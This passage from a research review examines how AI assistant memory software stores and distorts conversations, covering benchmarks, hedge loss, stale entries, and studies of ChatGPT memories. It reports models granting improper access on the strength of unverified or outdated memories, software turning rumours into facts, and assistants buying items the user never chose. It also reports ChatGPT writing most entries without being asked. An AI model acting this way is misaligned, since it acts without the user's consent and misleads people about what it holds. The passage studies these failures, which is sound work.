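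Omissions don't decrease in the same way. A one-sentence entry has less room for conditions and dates than a paragraph, and the model that writes it usually leaves out most of the conversation by design. The omission rate then depends on which facts should have been kept, and researchers testing memory software have to decide this before they can score it.

A memory entry that begins with "User" rarely confuses two names, but it can attribute to the user her husband's illness or a plan that the assistant suggested. She would recognize either error at once if she read the entry, whereas an outside checker would need the transcript. But chat assistants' users often have nothing prompting them to read their entries. The physicians at Davis had a draft in front of them and a reason to read it, and they still made no changes to 14.9 percent of the notes for which the researchers had editing data.

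## Experiments on what memory software keeps and drops

Researchers usually test memory software by having it process a conversation, asking questions about the conversation, and counting the correct answers, rather than grading the notes directly. The questions determine which facts matter, so nobody has to agree on a list beforehand. But an answer may be wrong because the model that wrote the notes left out the fact, the search missed it, or the model that answered misread it. The most informative experiments therefore change only the notes, or trace each wrong answer to the step that caused it.

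### The benchmarks

Most of the results come from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of conversations and questions. One of them, LoCoMo, has 10 conversations between two people. A conversation averages 294 turns over several dated sessions and is about 26,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Of the 1,986 questions, 446 have no answer in the conversation, so the right response is to decline. Some of the rest need a single fact, and others combine several facts, ask for a date or also require general knowledge.

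*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark closer to a chat assistant's work. People wrote its 500 questions, and each comes with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. The user mentions the relevant facts in passing. For example, he might mention that he bought a car last month while asking for help with car insurance. Each history also includes unrelated chats, and in LongMemEval-S it has about 115,000 tokens.

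The LongMemEval questions test five abilities: recalling a detail, combining facts from several chats, noticing that a fact has changed, reasoning about time, and declining to answer when the user never gave the information.

Language models wrote most of the conversations in both benchmarks, and people checked them, so the results may not fully apply to how real users talk about themselves.

### Changing only the stored text

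*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) isolates the effect of extraction by changing only the text in the memory of one question-answering system. In one version, the software cut the transcript into overlapping 512-character pieces and stored them unchanged, with their dates. In the other, GPT-4o mini read the conversation 40 turns at a time and wrote short entries, each with a supporting quotation, about things such as decisions, events and personal attributes.

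The remaining steps were identical. The software searched the store and gave the 15 best results to GPT-4o, which answered the question. GPT-4o mini then graded the answer. On a sample of 100 answers, its grades matched An's in 95 cases and an independent volunteer's in 89.

| Questions | Number | Correct with verbatim pieces | Correct with extracted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LoCoMo, main set** | 699 | 43.9% | 28.0% |
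| Combining facts | 282 | 35.5% | 22.3% |
| Dates and times | 321 | 50.2% | 31.2% |
| General knowledge also needed | 96 | 47.9% | 34.4% |
| **LoCoMo, single facts** | 841 | 82.6% | 49.3% |
| **LongMemEval-S, all** | 500 | 67.4% | 45.4% |
| Recalling a detail | 150 | 84.7% | 50.7% |
| Combining several chats | 121 | 62.8% | 34.7% |
| Changed facts | 72 | 77.8% | 69.4% |
| Dates and times | 127 | 50.4% | 36.2% |

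The verbatim pieces did better on every kind of question in the table. Their lead on questions about changed facts is small enough to be due to chance, but extraction should have had an advantage there, since a model can replace an old entry when the user's situation changes.

With no stored text, GPT-4o answered only 2.3 percent of the main LoCoMo questions correctly, so nearly all its correct answers depended on the memory. It answered 59.9 percent correctly when it read the whole conversation, so searching verbatim pieces also lost a good deal. On the longer histories of LongMemEval-S, the search did better than reading everything. Wu and colleagues report 60.6 percent for GPT-4o with the full history, compared with 67.4 percent for the pieces, although the graders differed. A model can benefit from seeing less text, as advocates of condensing predict, but the shorter text here consisted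 of unaltered excerpts from the transcript.

An replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o, a stronger model, to write the entries for three of the LoCoMo conversations, and the score barely changed, from 29.7 to 30.3 percent. This suggests that the entries' low score was not simply due to GPT-4o mini being too weak to write good ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the entries and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering, both versions improved but the gap grew, with the pieces scoring 53.9 percent and the entries 33.2 percent.

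Another objection is that 15 entries gave GPT-4o only about half as much text as 15 pieces, but allowing up to 60 entries raised their score by only 1.2 points.

The entries might also have been worse than those of software that people actually use, so An ran the official version of Mem0, memory software that developers can add to their assistants. GPT-4o wrote Mem0's entries and answered the questions, which this time included the single-fact ones. It answered 54.7 percent correctly with Mem0 and 69.9 percent with verbatim pieces. On questions about dates and times, it scored 19.3 percent with Mem0 and 59.2 percent with the pieces, but on questions that combined several facts, Mem0 was only about two points behind.

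### Wording and length

The verbatim pieces had two advantages over the entries. They kept the original text, and they were longer, so a relevant sentence usually came with its neighbors. To separate the two, An made another store by cutting the transcript into whole sentences, with at most 160 characters in each unit. GPT-4o mini answered the questions this time:

| Stored text | Average tokens per question | Correct |
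|---|---|---|
| Verbatim pieces of 512 characters | 2,127 | 42.8% |
| Verbatim sentences, more results | 2,140 | 36.2% |
| Verbatim sentences, 15 results | 1,010 | 32.2% |
| Extracted entries, 15 results | 1,159 | 26.5% |

With about the same total amount of text, short units scored 6.6 points lower than long ones, which is 40 percent of the 16.3-point gap between pieces and extracted entries. With 15 short results each, verbatim sentences scored 5.7 points higher than extracted entries, or 35 percent of that gap.

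The other 4 points came from giving the model more of the sentences. An attributes most of this gain to fidelity as well, because extra text had hardly helped the extracted entries. Keeping the original text therefore explains 35 to 60 percent of the gap, depending on how one counts those 4 points. That share includes the effects of both paraphrase and compression distortion, since the sentence store kept everything and the extraction step left things out.

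An also tried a much gentler kind of extraction, in which GPT-4o mini split every remark into self-contained statements, keeping nearly all the original words and skipping nothing. These statements scored about 36 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for ordinary entries and 47.4 percent for verbatim pieces. An concludes that even gentle rewriting reduces accuracy. But the statements were also short, and short verbatim sentences had scored 6.6 points lower than the verbatim pieces. Length could therefore account for more than half of the 11-point difference between the statements and the pieces.

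An used a program that deletes the less informative words from a transcript. Keeping 75 percent of the text gave a score of 46.9 percent, almost the same as the 47.4 percent from keeping all of it, but keeping half reduced the score to 36.9 percent.

### "Use type hints everywhere"

In another test, An planted four facts in each of 50 invented conversations. In one of them, a programmer asks the assistant to "use type hints everywhere", meaning labels in program code that specify what kind of value a variable should hold. After 40 turns the software compressed the conversation, and a model later answered questions about the planted facts.

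When the software had kept a summary, the answer was "The user prefers a consistent code style with type hints." This is recognizably the same request, but it omits "everywhere." An assistant with only this summary might leave type hints out of a short test script, against the user's request.

Answers from summaries contained the planted wording for 14 percent of the facts, compared with 91 percent for answers from verbatim pieces. This measure counts even harmless rewording as a failure. Summaries scored 19 percent on a looser measure that accepted close matches, though it also compared words rather than meaning. The test shows that summaries rarely keep the user's phrasing, but not how often the change would have led to worse help.

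Extracted entries did best, at 93 percent, because each one included a quotation. A quotation can preserve a qualifier, but only if the model writes an entry about the remark. This was easy here because each planted fact was one clear statement of a kind that the extraction instructions listed. The entries in the LoCoMo experiment also had quotations and still missed many answers.

### Lost conditions

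Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, designed tests that show which step of a memory system went wrong. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

- **Summary failure:** the memory contains the fact but has lost or changed an important detail. "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" might become "allergic to peanuts".
- **Storage failure:** the fact never enters the memory, or an outdated one stays there. Software that already has "Dan likes pizza" might reject "Dan likes burgers" as a contradiction.
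- **Retrieval failure:** the memory contains the fact, but the search doesn't return it.

If the search returns the right fact and the model still answers wrongly, the researchers count a reasoning error, which isn't the memory's fault.

GPT-5 mini classified each failure by checking, in order, whether the memory held any trace of the fact, whether the critical details were intact, and whether the search had returned them. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 98.4 percent of the classifications were correct. They tested four programs: Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem.

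One test consists of 100 rules about invented characters. For example, a short essay about a negotiator called Sylas mentions that he draws elaborate maps "only if he has just finished a negotiation". The model must then answer whether Sylas, who has just been meditating, would draw one now. If the software has stored the rule as "Sylas draws elaborate maps", the model lacks the condition it needs to work out that he wouldn't.

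In a harder version, the essay spreads the rule over three sentences and never uses words like "if" or "only". All four programs lost or altered important details in this version, mainly because of summary failures.

In one example, Thorne starts building miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The question was whether he would start on a day when it was about 5. The search returned one entry about how he builds and tests the automatons, and another that covered a motivation chart on his workshop wall, with stickers for weeks when his focus spikes.

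The model answered "Probably not a full new build right now", but added that he might tinker. The correct answer was a plain no. The entries kept the activity and a hint that motivation mattered, but lost the threshold, so the model's answer was a guess. It was in the right direction because 5 out of 10 is a middling score. With a score of 7, the same entries could easily have led to a yes.

The harder version probably overstates how much the programs lost, because its answer key can be stricter than the essay. One essay describes a man called Gideon who paints tiny sailboats inside teacups, "usually" when he is in a wistful mood. The answer key treats the mood as a definite trigger. An entry that kept "usually" would be faithful to the essay, but a model that read it and answered "probably" could be marked wrong. The easier version, which states the whole rule in one sentence, is a fairer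 test of whether software preserves a stated condition.

In tests with long descriptions of a person, most programs lost details when compressing the text, but Mem0 often failed to store them at all. It relies on a model to issue a separate command for each change to the memory, and the model issued too few for a long text. When a question required several separate preferences, such as all the hats a user likes to wear, the entries were usually in memory, but the search didn't find them all.

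These results suggest a trade-off in entry length. Programs that wrote longer entries tended to do better in the tests where lost detail was the main problem, but long entries made the right ones harder to find in the test of separate preferences.

Garg and colleagues also varied the model inside the memory software, using GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. Stronger models didn't improve accuracy on most tests and sometimes reduced it, possibly because they wrote wordier entries. The researchers conclude that the software's design, rather than the model's intelligence, limits accuracy. This agrees with An's result when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o mini. But at least three of the four models are small and inexpensive, so the comparison doesn't show whether a company's best model would write better notes.

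### Longer conversations

A model may also write fewer memory entries when its input is longer. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) note that a LongMemEval session has only about 2,100 tokens, while a request to a language model in real use averages more than 5,400. They joined LongMemEval sessions into longer ones and ran Mem0 on them, with GPT-4.1 mini writing the entries.

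As the sessions grew longer, Mem0 produced fewer entries and less text in total, and its answers became less accurate. Much of the information needed for the answers was incomplete or missing. The drop in output fits the finding that Mem0 issued too few commands for long descriptions.

A remark in the middle of a long chat may therefore be less likely to reach the memory than the same remark in a short one. Software that saves notes during the chat could reduce this risk because the model has less new text to process each time.

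Cai and colleagues propose keeping the transcript instead and dividing it by topic. With GPT-5 mini answering, their system, Threader, got 90.6 percent of the LongMemEval questions right, compared with 57.2 percent for Mem0. EverMemOS, which has a model write structured memories, reached 84.8 percent. These systems also search differently, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the stored text as An's experiment does. Still, Mem0 and EverMemOS both rewrite conversations, and their scores differ by 27.6 points, while EverMemOS is only 5.8 points behind Threader.

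### Where extracted notes help

Wu and colleagues compared several ways of storing a chat history. The best unit was a single round (one user message and the reply) rather than a whole session. Condensing the rounds into separate facts about the user reduced overall accuracy but improved answers to questions that required information from several chats.

An found the opposite for such questions, with 34.7 percent answered correctly from extracted entries and 62.8 percent from verbatim pieces. Kfir and Kfir (2026) review evidence on memory systems in *KV-LTM*. They note that Wu and colleagues extracted facts one round at a time, and argue that the effect depends on the size of the stored unit and the type of question. An's software extracted entries from 40 turns at once, which gave it more chances to skip something. The two experiments also used different searches, so this explanation is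 uncertain.

Extracted entries did outperform verbatim pieces in one of An's own tests, where questions combined two or three planted facts, such as a decision and the reason for it. Entries passed 81 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for verbatim pieces. An entry contains a fact without the surrounding conversation, so the same number of search results can cover more facts.

This is weak evidence for extraction in general. Each planted fact fitted exactly one entry, which rarely happens in ordinary conversation, and the advantage disappeared on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. A simpler search of verbatim text passed 55.5 percent of the time, so much of the difference came from how the software searched rather than what it stored.

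LongMemEval's 30 preference questions, which require the assistant to apply something the user likes or dislikes, provide better evidence. With the small model GPT-5 nano answering, Threader got 63.3 percent right, EverMemOS got 90 percent, and MemOS, another program that builds memories in advance, got all of them. With the stronger GPT-5 mini, Threader rose to 96.7 percent. Notes seem to help a weak model because they already state the preference, which a stronger model can infer from the original chats. Mem0's notes didn't help, since it scored 26.7 percent with either model.

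On PersonaMem, a benchmark with much longer sessions, Mem0 scored 48.7 percent overall to Threader's 70 percent when GPT-5 mini answered the questions. But Mem0 scored slightly higher on questions about how a preference had changed over time, with 66.9 percent to Threader's 63.3 percent.

Extracted entries also made GPT-4o somewhat less likely to answer unanswerable questions. It correctly declined 15 percent of those in LoCoMo with entries and 6.5 percent with verbatim pieces. The transcript often contains something close to the subject of the question, and the model treats it as the answer. An points out that this rewards storing less rather than extracting better, and both rates are very low. On LongMemEval's 30 unanswerable questions, the model correctly declined one more with the pieces than with entries.

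### Keeping both

An assistant can store both notes and the transcript. When An stored extracted entries alongside the verbatim pieces, accuracy was 42.5 percent on LoCoMo and 64.6 percent on LongMemEval-S, compared with 43.9 and 67.4 percent for the pieces alone. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Adding entries didn't improve accuracy in these tests, though the results don't prove that it is harmless. In a later run, storing both restored only part of the entries' advantage on unanswerable questions.

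Wu and colleagues found it more useful to keep the original rounds as the text the model reads and add extracted facts only to the search index. The search found more of the relevant rounds (9.4 percent higher recall), and accuracy improved by 5.4 percent. A badly extracted fact can still lead the search to the wrong conversation, but the model doesn't have to rely on that fact's wording.

Cost is one reason to use notes alone, though the saving per correct answer was small in An's experiment. Extraction made each question about 40 percent cheaper because GPT-4o had less to read, but it also led to fewer correct answers. A thousand correct answers cost $11.90 with entries and $12.50 with pieces.

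### Which details disappeared

To find out why the entries failed, An examined 147 LoCoMo questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly from verbatim pieces but not from entries. For 58 of them, the words of the answer appeared together in one turn of the conversation, so it was possible to check whether those words had reached the memory:

| What happened to the answer's words | Questions |
|---|---|
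| They appeared in no entry | 17 |
| They survived only in raw text that the software had copied as context | 23 |
| They were in an extracted entry, but the model still didn't give the right answer | 18 |

Because an entry can preserve a fact in other words, An also had a model judge whether any of the most similar entries gave the answer. An extracted entry was sufficient for only 5 of the 115 questions for which this check was reliable, so most of these failures were omissions rather than misleading paraphrases. These results don't give an overall omission rate, because An selected questions on which the entries had already failed.

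The evidence of loss is strongest for dates and times, which showed the largest gap within the main LoCoMo set and by far the largest in the test of Mem0. People often write "yesterday" or "last Tuesday" instead of a date. If a verbatim piece contains "yesterday" and the date of the chat, 8 May 2023, a model can work out that the event happened on 7 May. It can't recover the date from an entry that records only the event.

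An's reading of the failures suggests three other kinds of detail that extraction tends to miss:

- facts that speakers imply without stating them outright, such as that one of them is single
- feelings, such as having been anxious about something
- negations and constraints, such as not wanting something, which the model sometimes left out and sometimes reversed

An doesn't count these separately, so we don't know which are most common. In Garg and colleagues' examples, the programs also lost exact thresholds and "only when" conditions. Besides Thorne's 8 out of 10, they dropped the requirement that a cat's laser-pointer chase last five minutes, and the rule that a captain recites a proverb only when someone offers him black tea. These losses largely match Petrov and colleagues' prediction that summaries would drop exact values, negations and times. Most of the questions have definite answers,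 so the results are much less informative about whether words like "probably" survive.

The models in these experiments are older than those in today's assistants. An's main results come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which date from 2024. Cai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, which dates from 2025, to write the entries. The newest models that wrote entries in any of these tests, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1, are from early 2026.

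## Experiments on how tentative remarks become firm facts

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tests what happens to hedges using a task in which a misreading has a visible result. A model reads a memory entry about an employee called Alice and decides on requests to use company resources. It can grant or deny a request, or escalate it if it can't tell what clearance Alice has. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner.

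### A remark that was true once

The case closest to ordinary use involves no lying. Someone mentions early in a chat that Alice has become an admin, the chat moves on to other subjects, and her clearance later goes back to viewer. Kwon ran chats like this through Mem0 and LangMem, a memory library from the software company LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the entries and decided on 16 requests.

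When the same chat also contained the news that Alice was a viewer again, both programs updated their entries, and Claude wrongly granted no requests. When the change happened outside the chat, both programs still listed her as an admin for all four chats. Claude then wrongly granted 69 percent of the requests with Mem0's entries and 75 percent with LangMem's. These figures depend partly on which requests Kwon chose.

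The entries were accurate when the software wrote them. LangMem stored "Alice was promoted to admin last week", which is misleading as soon as the week has passed. Mem0 replaced "last week" with "around June 19, 2026", so a reader could have seen that the information might be old, but Claude still granted requests. A chat assistant could easily end up with an outdated entry too, for example if a user mentions a new job, leaves it four months later, and has no reason to tell the assistant.

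Even if she mentions it in a later chat, the software has to recognize which entry the news replaces. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested software that files each fact under a label, such as the time of a particular meeting, and retires the old value when a new one arrives. None of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value when the software used these labels, but 70.3 percent did when it ignored them, usually next to the current value. The benchmark revised 80 percent of its facts, which makes outdated values unusually common. But when language models had to assign labels to facts in LongMemEval's chats without a supplied list, they matched at most 6.2 percent of the revisions to the facts being replaced.

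### What extraction does to a tentative remark

To test whether extraction was responsible, Kwon compared Mem0 and LangMem with a verbatim store. This time the remark that Alice had become an admin was false from the start. Mem0 and LangMem always recorded it as a fact without naming the speaker. The verbatim store always kept the speaker, but this was inevitable because it put "user:" in front of each message, which Kwon counted as naming the speaker.

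Kwon tested how Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B used the stored text. All five relied on the extracted entries and granted requests that Alice's real clearance didn't allow. When the models read the original remark instead, Claude Sonnet took its casual wording into account and stopped granting these requests, but the other four granted just as many as before.

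Kwon also had four models write Mem0's entries from five versions of the remark:

| Model writing the entries | No sign of uncertainty in the entry | No speaker in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Kwon describes this as removing the hedge and concludes that extraction itself causes it, whichever model is used. But the five versions contain hardly any hedges. One is "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", and another begins "Just confirming". A careful person might also write these down as facts. The test shows that models turn casual remarks into plain statements, a weaker finding than that they delete words like "probably".

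In another experiment, Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gave Mem0 ten remarks clearly marked as hearsay. Mem0 stored nothing for two, and a program that compares each entry with its source flagged five of the other eight. With so few entries, the true rate for such remarks could be from about 30 to 85 percent. The program also wrongly flagged one of five entries made from confident remarks.

The entries themselves are clearer evidence. Mem0 turned the rumor "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" into a statement that she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". That date is invented, and Mem0 made up dates in two of the 13 entries from this test. In another entry, "reportedly" became "user reports", which makes the user the source of something they may only have heard.

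Kwon also tested Zep, a memory service that stores facts as links between people and things and tries to update them when circumstances change. It received three kinds of claim about twelve invented people:

| Claim | Stored as a flat fact |
|---|---|
| The person is "probably" an admin | 0 of 12 |
| Someone is named as the source of the claim | 12 of 12 |
| "Rumor has it" that the person was promoted | 11 of 12 |

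The zero doesn't show whether Zep kept the word "probably" or stored no fact at all. Zep also keeps the original message, so the hearsay isn't lost, but a model may first retrieve the version that states it as fact.

Nearly everything in a chat assistant's memory comes from the user, so an entry can omit "the user said" without misleading anyone. But if a user writes "my sister thinks I'm allergic to penicillin", omitting the sister removes the reason for doubt. If other software behaves like Zep, that remark is more likely to be stored as a firm fact than "I'll probably take the Lisbon job".

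### How models read the entries

A lost hedge matters only if it would have changed what the model did. To test this, Kwon left out the memory software and put different versions of the false claim directly into the model's instructions. The table shows the share of requests that each model wrongly granted:

| Wording of the claim that Alice is an admin | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
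|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Official record named as the source | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figure of 81 percent comes from the mix of requests. It means that a model granted everything an admin could have had.

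Naming a source made little difference, except that Claude Haiku was more cautious when the source was a user. The claim's apparent confidence did matter, but most models did not treat a claim as less confident when it included "reportedly". Other words for hearsay had inconsistent effects. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet granted nothing improper when the claim began "I heard", while Llama treated it exactly like a flat statement.

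The models' written reasons suggest two different problems in how they handled "reportedly". GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt when they granted a request. In 18 of 19 cases, Claude Sonnet noted that nobody had verified the clearance but granted the request anyway.

Better models may be less prone to this. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5 percent of requests when the claim was hearsay, compared with 54 percent for GPT-4o mini. But the smaller GPT-5.4 mini granted 41 percent, and companies often use small models to save money.

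When Alice was an admin but the memory falsely described her as a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested denied her legitimate requests every time, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain these results. Hedging the false claim made Claude Sonnet and Llama escalate her requests instead, but it didn't have this effect on GPT-4o mini.

In a second task, models approved spending on the basis of an overstated budget. Again, it made no difference whether a figure stated without a hedge came with a source. The word "probably" had stopped Claude Sonnet from granting any improper request in the first task, but here it only reduced Sonnet's wrong approvals from 38 to 33 percent. Adding that nobody had ever reconciled the figure reduced wrong approvals to 5 percent or less for every model. A preserved hedge may therefore need to be quite explicit before a model acts on it.

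### Remedies

One simple remedy is to label the entry "unverified". With Mem0's entries, the label reduced wrong grants from 72 percent to between 28 and 52 percent, depending on the model, but it also made some models too cautious. When the entry was correct, Claude Haiku escalated 74 percent of requests it could have decided, though Qwen escalated none.

A direct instruction not to trust the memory eliminated wrong grants in this task. But when Kwon gave the models a correct entry with the same instruction, they escalated every request, which made the memory useless.

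Changing how the software wrote the entry worked better. Kwon told the extracting model to keep any hedge, source or sign of casualness and to "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". For hedged hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45 to 10 percent and escalations rose from 35 to 70 percent. All five remarks still reached the memory. Confident statements stayed confident, and the model acted on them correctly.

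Kwon thinks this helps because it puts the doubt into the claim itself. A model can ignore a label next to "Alice is an admin" more easily than the "probably" in "Alice is probably an admin". The remedy only requires changing an instruction, but Kwon tried it on very few remarks, and the extracting model still dropped some of the hedges. Preserving hedges also wouldn't stop someone from planting a false memory by stating it with confidence.

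A hedge recorded in a memory entry can still disappear when a model condenses several entries into a summary. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested whether the hedge's format affects whether it survives. Each of 60 claims appeared once with its source and degree of certainty in brackets, and once with the same information on separate lines labelled "source" and "certainty". A model then had to condense eight notes into either 25 or 12 words.

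| Model | Doubt survived from brackets | Doubt survived from labelled lines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 13.1% | 28.6% |

Kwon published a prediction before running the test on the new claims, which makes the result more convincing. But the labelled format still lost the doubt most of the time on Claude Haiku, and its advantage was small when the model had more room. It also worked badly when two sources disagreed, because it had only one line for the source.

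Some memory software has fields like these. *Reglos* (2026) describes a design that stores each fact with links to the messages it came from. It also records when the fact holds, when the software learned it, and whether it is the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. The extraction template in *MemGuard* (2026) has a field for the date of an event and another that marks a fact as uncertain. These fields make entries easier to check, but the results with the "unverified" label suggest that some models would act on an entry even if it were marked "uncertain: true".

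The most effective remedy was a second source. When Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory as well as the false memory, they made the right decision every time and never escalated. But the directory was always right, so the test doesn't show what models do when both sources are unreliable. A chat assistant also has no directory of its users' plans. It can check the transcript for what a user said, but usually only the user can tell it whether that is still true.

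### How often hedges disappear

These rates all come from a few invented situations, so they don't estimate how often hedges disappear in real use. Kwon's work on real emails comes closer, but it doesn't give an overall rate either.

For *FACTWASH*, Kwon had a model write 1,415 memory entries from emails at the energy company Enron. Kwon then read a sample without knowing which entries the checking program had flagged. Of the 94 entries with a clear verdict, 29 would have misled a reader. Kwon deliberately included a high proportion of flagged entries in the sample, so this isn't the error rate for all 1,415.

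Only two of the 29 entries had lost a hedge, a source or a similar qualification. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. For example, an email asking Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report became the entry "Lynn works with Steve in logistics." By contrast, 11 of 20 misleading entries from invented chats full of hearsay had lost a hedge or similar qualification. Lost hedges therefore seem to be a serious problem mainly when people pass on things they aren't sure of, which they may do more often in personal chats than in business email.

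The judgments are also uncertain. Only Kwon labelled the emails, and on a second reading Kwon gave 28 of 40 entries the same label as before.

Asking a model to look for misleading entries isn't reliable. In a set with 20 misleading entries, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 6 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 found 10. They often approved an entry because its central fact was intact. The checking program, which relies mostly on lists of words, found 19, though about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. On unfamiliar wordings, however, Claude Haiku found 92 percent of the misleading entries and the program found 58 percent. A word list can cover the limited number of ways to write "not" in English, but people express doubt in too many ways to list, such as "scuttlebutt" or "my sense is".

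### Suggestions stored as the user's views

An entry can also attribute the assistant's own idea to the user. The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from two studies of invented conversations, neither of which tested the memory of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user ignored the suggestion and asked when her passport expired. LangMem then stored that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks" and gave an example of one she had chosen, although she had made no such choice. When she later asked for another audiobook, all four models tested bought the author's version without checking.

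The researchers compared 40 scenarios in which only the user's response to the suggestion varied. The table shows how many of the resulting memories presented the suggestion as the user's general preference:

| User's response | Mem0 | MemOS | LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed explicitly | 83% | 57% | 84% |
| Continued with the task without agreeing | 22% | 5% | 79% |
| Changed the subject | 10% | 2% | 77% |

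The same model wrote the memories for all three programs, so the differences come from the software's design. LangMem barely distinguished agreement from silence, whereas MemOS rarely mistook silence for a preference but missed many cases of real agreement.

Two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, made the error more often. Of the ignored suggestions they stored, they recorded 86 to 100 percent as confirmed information or facts about the user. They didn't store every ignored suggestion, so the share of all ignored suggestions that became supposed facts was lower, from about 19 to 63 percent depending on the assistant and the model it used.

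Real users often leave their views unclear. Chen and colleagues examined 395 suggestions that ChatGPT made about how it would proceed, taken from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Users explicitly agreed to only 7 percent without conditions. They ignored 24 percent, and after another 41 percent they carried on without saying yes or no. These figures show how often memory software would have to interpret silence, but they don't measure how often it would do so incorrectly.

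The other study, *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), looked at false details rather than suggestions. In its invented conversations, the assistant sometimes mentioned something untrue about the user, who never confirmed it. In one example, the assistant refers to a user's friends as Linda and Mark. The user calls them Linda and Joseph, but the memory still records Mark. Mem0 stored 43 percent of such false details and MemOS 55 percent. Memobase stored only 19 percent, but it also captured only 15 percent of the information it should have stored.

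MemOS therefore did very well with ignored suggestions and badly with false details. The two studies measure different things, so a program's result on either test is weak evidence of how often it confuses speakers in general.

Keeping the transcript doesn't solve the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested whether models would act on a suggestion the user had accepted and ask about the same suggestion when the user had ignored it. With the whole conversation available, the models did both correctly in only 3 to 14 percent of cases. It helped to record who had proposed something, whether the user had accepted it and where it applied, and to check this record and the original conversation before acting. With LangMem, this reduced the rate of unauthorized actions from 30 to 9 percent for one model and from 44 to 8 percent for another.

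## What studies of deployed assistants have found

Researchers have examined memory entries that ChatGPT wrote about real users. Some users donated their ChatGPT data exports to research, and these exports used to include the memory entries together with the conversations that led to them.

### Entries that nobody asked for

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, collected exports from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who each had at least 100 conversations. The exports contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. The researchers could trace each entry to the message that triggered it and compare the entry with the user's own words.

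Only 84 entries, or 4 percent, followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT wrote the other 96 percent without a detected request. The keyword search may have missed some requests, because the phrases the paper lists are all English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. It may also have counted messages that weren't requests, because one keyword was "store", which also appears in messages about shopping.

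Two analyses of a larger collection also found that requests were rare. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found them for 4.64 percent of the entries. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella had GPT-5 label 12,112 entries from what appear to be the same users, and it found signs of a request in only 0.6 percent. Garimella calls this a first pass that took a few hours, so the figure is rough.

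Someone who asks ChatGPT to remember a fact knows that a note exists and roughly what it should say. For nearly all of these entries, though, the only sign the user got was a notification in the chat. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, the notification didn't appear every time.

### Stated, inferred and unsupported entries

Dash and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how well each memory entry followed from what the user had written. When it could see the user's full history, it rated 77 percent of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Two of the researchers also rated 50 entries and agreed with the model about 94 percent of the time.

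The paper gives examples for each rating. In most of these, GPT-4o saw only the message that triggered the entry:

| Rating | User's message | Memory entry |
|---|---|---|
| Directly stated | "I already reverted the senate's ability to dissolve the house in this model" | "User has reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model." |
| Paraphrased | Asks for help preparing questions to ask an employer at the end of a job interview | The user is preparing for an interview for that job |
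| Logically inferred | Asks what a sentence by the philosopher Schopenhauer means | The user is exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject |
| Weakly supported | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana." |
| Weakly supported | Asks for a more interesting occupation for someone, but not travel writer or photographer | The person's occupation is now creative director for a sustainable fashion brand |
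| Unsupported | Asks for a cover letter and uploads a file | The user's name |

The Nirvana entry is a small paraphrase distortion. The user probably likes Nirvana, but might have been making a playlist for a friend. If the guess is wrong, ChatGPT could base music recommendations on it for months.

An entry with a low rating may still be true. The user's name was probably in the uploaded file, which GPT-4o couldn't see. The creative director job isn't in the user's message either, so ChatGPT presumably suggested it. In that case, the entry accurately records the revised text only if the user kept the suggestion, which we can't tell from the rating.

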